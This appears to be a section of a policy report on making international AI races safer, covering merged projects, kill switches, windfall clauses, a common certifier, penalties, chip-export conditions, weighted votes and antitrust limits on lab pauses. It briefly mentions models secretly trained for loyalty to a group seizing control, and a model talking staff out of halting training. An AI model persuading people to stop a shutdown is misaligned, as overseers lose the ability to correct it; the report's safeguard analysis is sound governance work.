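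Forethought's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors selling similar models, the rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also become closely tied to the US government. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the models to be loyal to it and use them to seize control.

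The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and governments could ban it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers such limits weaker than real competition, because governments can reverse them. An ally such as Britain would also have fewer people able to check the project's safety claims if it merged its only frontier lab into the project.

Forethought has also published the opposing case. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies. If the coalition had a temporary monopoly on AGI, it could slow down when the technology became most dangerous, and even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. It could also protect model weights more easily and ban some dangerous uses. Each government would fear being dominated by the others, so each would demand checks on the project's power. The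 author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous AI is. Forethought's note against merging puts the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% should care more about slowing the race and less about concentrated power. The note also says it could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain separate labs, or if only a merged project could keep its models secure. It concludes that designing either arrangement well matters more than choosing between them.

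### Safeguards inside the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether to create one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that the model could not talk them out of stopping. The person who raised the alarm might have an hour to justify it to separate compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, a board of technical experts would decide within hours whether training could resume.

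A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each major step, such as starting to train a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to new systems. Before each vote, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is acceptably safe.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, so people who want to slow down would not have to prove that a model is dangerous. The project would also avoid a problem labs have with their own thresholds, which competitors can undermine. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following the rule would probably mean pausing. Leaders who feared an adversary might accept an inconclusive test instead of pausing.

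### Sharing the winnings

Labs would have less reason to race if losing were less bad for them. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which every lab promises in advance to give part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They add it to the basic race model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its rival's enmity.

Let t be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let w be how bad a lab thinks it is for good causes to get the money, on a scale from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause changes enmity from e to

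e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × w)

Take the earlier example of a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and suppose w is 0.3. Bova and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Share given away | Enmity after the clause | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

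Both labs gain by promising to give away most of the prize. Without that promise, the leader keeps the whole prize but has only a 40% chance of surviving to enjoy it.

Labs can also sign the clause before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two labs with enmity of 0.5 face a 23% chance of disaster without the clause. If they pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero, and both are better off as long as w is no more than about 0.4. The clause becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, and labs rarely want to abandon it once they learn each other's capabilities.

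However, every competitor has to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once they all have. This protects early signers but lets any one lab block the scheme. A clause signed only by allied labs would not reduce a Chinese lab's enmity. If that lab were only 0.1 behind and had enmity of 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.1 however much the allies shared.

The arrangement also depends on the winner paying what it promised, and a company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to defy a court order to pay. Governments may be harder to satisfy than companies because they also compete for military strength and prestige, which can't be donated the way money can.

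Paying the runner-up directly would need a smaller transfer. Suppose the winner gives the other lab a share x of the prize, and both value the money equally. The follower then holds back as long as

(s − D)(1 − x) ≤ s(1 − e + x)

where s is the leader's safety and D is its lead. In the example, giving the runner-up a sixth of the prize is enough for full safety. This variant is an illustration and not a published result. It could also attract new labs that hoped to come second, and a payment between rivals would look much more like a cartel than a donation does.

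### A common certifier

Sharing profits makes cheating less tempting but does not reveal who is cheating. A common certifier could detect cheating and stop any lab in the bloc from training or releasing a model that had not passed its tests, so no government could turn to a more permissive lab. The labs would not have to merge. Forethought suggests that separate labs could keep competing but need a central body's permission to train significantly more capable AI.

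Much depends on who appoints the certifier. For the board of a US project, Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

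Allied governments could similarly appoint members from a list drawn up by their scientific academies, each for one long, non-renewable term. A member from a country with a national champion could sit out votes on that company. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that expertise in AI risk is much less settled than in nuclear safety. Machine learning researchers in general give lower estimates of the risk than people who work on safety, so a government could get the answer it wanted through its choice of experts.

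The voting rule could also help a government protect its national champion. Suppose nine governments each appoint one expert. If stopping a model takes six votes, the government needs only three other experts to side with its own, compared with five if letting the model proceed takes six votes.

Funding can create similar problems. If the certifier earned a fee for each model it approved, it would have a reason to approve more of them. If governments paid voluntarily, the largest contributor could threaten to stop paying. A levy on every lab's spending on computing, at a rate fixed for several years, would avoid both problems. If the labs spent $200 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million.

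The certifier should also be free to publish its findings, as METR is at Anthropic, so that a government could not suppress a bad result. National institutes should probably keep testing too, because a single certifier would repeat its mistakes with every lab. If two bodies working independently each miss a given fault 20% of the time, both would miss it only 4% of the time.

### How large would the penalties have to be?

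Suppose a lab gains 10 by skipping a required test, and inspectors catch 30% of cheats. The lab's expected penalty is 0.3 times the full penalty, so the full penalty must exceed 10/0.3, or about 33.3, to deter cheating. If the lab also has to give up the gain when caught, the penalty need only exceed about 23.3.

| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty if the lab keeps the gain | Minimum penalty if it loses the gain |
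|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 30% | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

The lab must also believe that the bloc will impose the penalty. If the lab expects to escape punishment half the time after being caught, the minimum penalty rises from 33.3 to 66.7.

A bloc might well let off a member it needs, such as the Netherlands, which supplies chip-making machines. Inspectors would catch a Dutch lab only after it had skipped a safety test, so forgiving it would look better than risking the supply of machines. If the Dutch government expects this, it has little reason to police the lab. The United States did punish Toshiba severely for its subsidiary's illegal sales, but in that case the leading state punished another country's company, and the alliance did not have to discipline its leader.

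Members can also leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that many treaties allow withdrawal, and suggests four months' notice for an agreement on AI. He thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations unless states can switch off each other's chips. If belonging to the bloc is worth 20 to a member, it would rather leave than accept a penalty of 33.3. If the penalty is limited to 20, inspectors would have to catch cheating more than half the time to deter it.

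Better inspection is therefore probably more useful than threats of huge fines. The bloc could also collect deposits from members in advance, so that it could punish a violation by keeping the money instead of having to collect a fine. For a lab, the most credible penalty may be losing permission to release the model. This harms the bloc relatively little if other labs can do the work. It also takes away the prize, as was needed to deter unsafe play in Han and colleagues' model of a short race.

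### Chips and models for members that comply

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which member states would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to be following its safety rules. He models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which similarly restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment. Governments would apply the same condition at home, so a lab that avoided oversight could not build up enough chips to train a frontier model.

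Losing access to chips would be a serious penalty because a lab's stockpile would go out of date within months or a few years. Few countries would have to agree to the scheme, since the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect little other trade. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

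Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and inspectors would check a random sample to see whether anyone had diverted them. Later chips might need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, so that the bloc could disable smuggled ones. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to train models with fewer chips. Countries that had to prove compliance might also resent those that set the rules. The suppliers would lose sales each time they enforced the agreement, as the Dutch dispute over ASML shows.

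The agreement would be weakest against the United States. American companies design the leading chips, and most of the bloc's frontier labs are American. If the US government exempted a lab from a safety test, enforcing the agreement would mean withholding chips from the country that leads it. Taiwan and the Netherlands could do that in principle, but Taiwan would probably not risk its American military protection over a skipped test.

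A technical change could make it harder for Washington to exempt itself. Belfield describes chips that would not begin a frontier training run until several parties had approved it cryptographically, effectively giving each of them a veto. The United States would have to agree to install such a system, and the technology needs more development. A member could also abuse its veto, for example by blocking an American training run until its own national champion got a better contract.

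Access to models could work in a similar way. In June 2026 Washington unilaterally cut its allies off from Anthropic's strongest models. If the bloc agreed in advance that a country would lose access only for breaking specified safety rules, the threat of losing it would encourage compliance, and allies would have less reason to fear being cut off in an unrelated dispute.

### Fixed shares and weighted votes

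Forethought's proposal for an international project draws on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly developed satellite communications. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission.

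Forethought divides ownership as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would share 15%.
- All countries that follow the rules would share 10%.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

Each member's share of the profits would depend on how much it had invested, so it would not lose that share by pausing to run a test. In the earlier worked example, that was enough to make a member test voluntarily.

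Members would still disagree about how long to wait. If a delay cost the project $10 billion in profits, the United States would lose $5.2 billion, while a founder with a 2% share would lose $200 million. Smaller members could therefore accept a longer delay more easily. The members would also compete over which company won the contract to develop the models and which allies got the half of the project's computing power located outside the United States.

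Votes would match ownership shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Choosing the lab, releasing a model and enforcing the rules would each require two thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore need other members' support to release a model, but it could also block any attempt to punish it, because the other members would hold at most 48% of the votes. Forethought assumes that the United States would not join with less influence, so removing this veto might mean having no American member.

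Forethought's summary of the plan adds that two thirds of the founding members must agree to major decisions. Any four of the nine could then stop a release, which would give allies much more power than the consultation Belfield expects. But the draft treaty's voting rules omit this condition and give companies no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Washington could then make major decisions alone too, unless the treaty counted votes as a share of all ownership.

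The plan would also give allies physical control. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse this. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement.

### Agreements between labs

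Labs could also make their own agreement to slow down, which would reduce each lab's fear that a rival will overtake it. Such an agreement might be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering its benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

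The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four versions:

| How labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a safety test | Considerable, because it looks like a limit on output |
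| Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, but objective tests and an independent auditor help |
| A law requires the pause | None |

A contract would bind the labs more firmly than separate decisions, but it carries the greatest legal risk. If the contract were illegal, a court would be unlikely to enforce it, so a lab that broke it might face no penalty.

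Felstead thinks many other kinds of cooperation are probably lawful, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. But legal uncertainty can deter labs from even a lawful arrangement. He suggests amending a 1993 law on joint research to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. Congress could also exempt the exchange of safety information from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2015. New guidelines from the antitrust agencies would be quicker, but private companies could still sue.

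The request for an antitrust exemption became controversial in September 2026, when Amodei called for a narrow one covering some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian lab Cohere, also objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules. His objection matters in a bloc because an agreement among the largest American labs could hold back an ally's leading lab while appearing to protect everyone.

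OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. The officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* largely agree that existing law allows real cooperation on safety. But the article adds that earlier government guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

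A narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let labs share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a source told Bloomberg that the measure had become part of the annual defence bill by mid-September. As described, it would help labs warn each other but would not let them agree to wait.

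An American exemption would also not protect a lab from European competition law. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* recounts that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case shows why regulators should be able to inspect an agreement that labs describe as safety cooperation. It does not show that Brussels would punish a safety pause, since the carmakers had agreed to limit an improvement that benefited the public.

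A legal requirement to pause would avoid most of these problems. If each member government passed a law to enforce the common certifier's decisions, labs could all pause without making a private deal. Governments would then have to accept decisions that hurt their own leading labs.

| Proposal | Incentive changed | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged project | No allied lab can win by releasing first | Power is concentrated, and teams may still race | Race models and argument |
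| Windfall clause | Losing costs less | Every lab must sign, and the winner must pay | Race model |
| Common certifier with penalties | Cheating can cost more than it gains | Members may protect champions or refuse to punish a partner they need | SUBSAFE, under a single navy |
| Conditional chips and models | Breaking rules cuts off supplies | The leading state can exempt itself | Comparison with nuclear export rules |
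| Fixed shares and weighted votes | Testing does not move work to an ally | The United States can block enforcement | Worked example and draft treaty |
| Agreements between labs | Each lab has less fear of being overtaken | Antitrust law, and no reliable penalty | Legal analysis; joint tests in 2025, but no joint pause |
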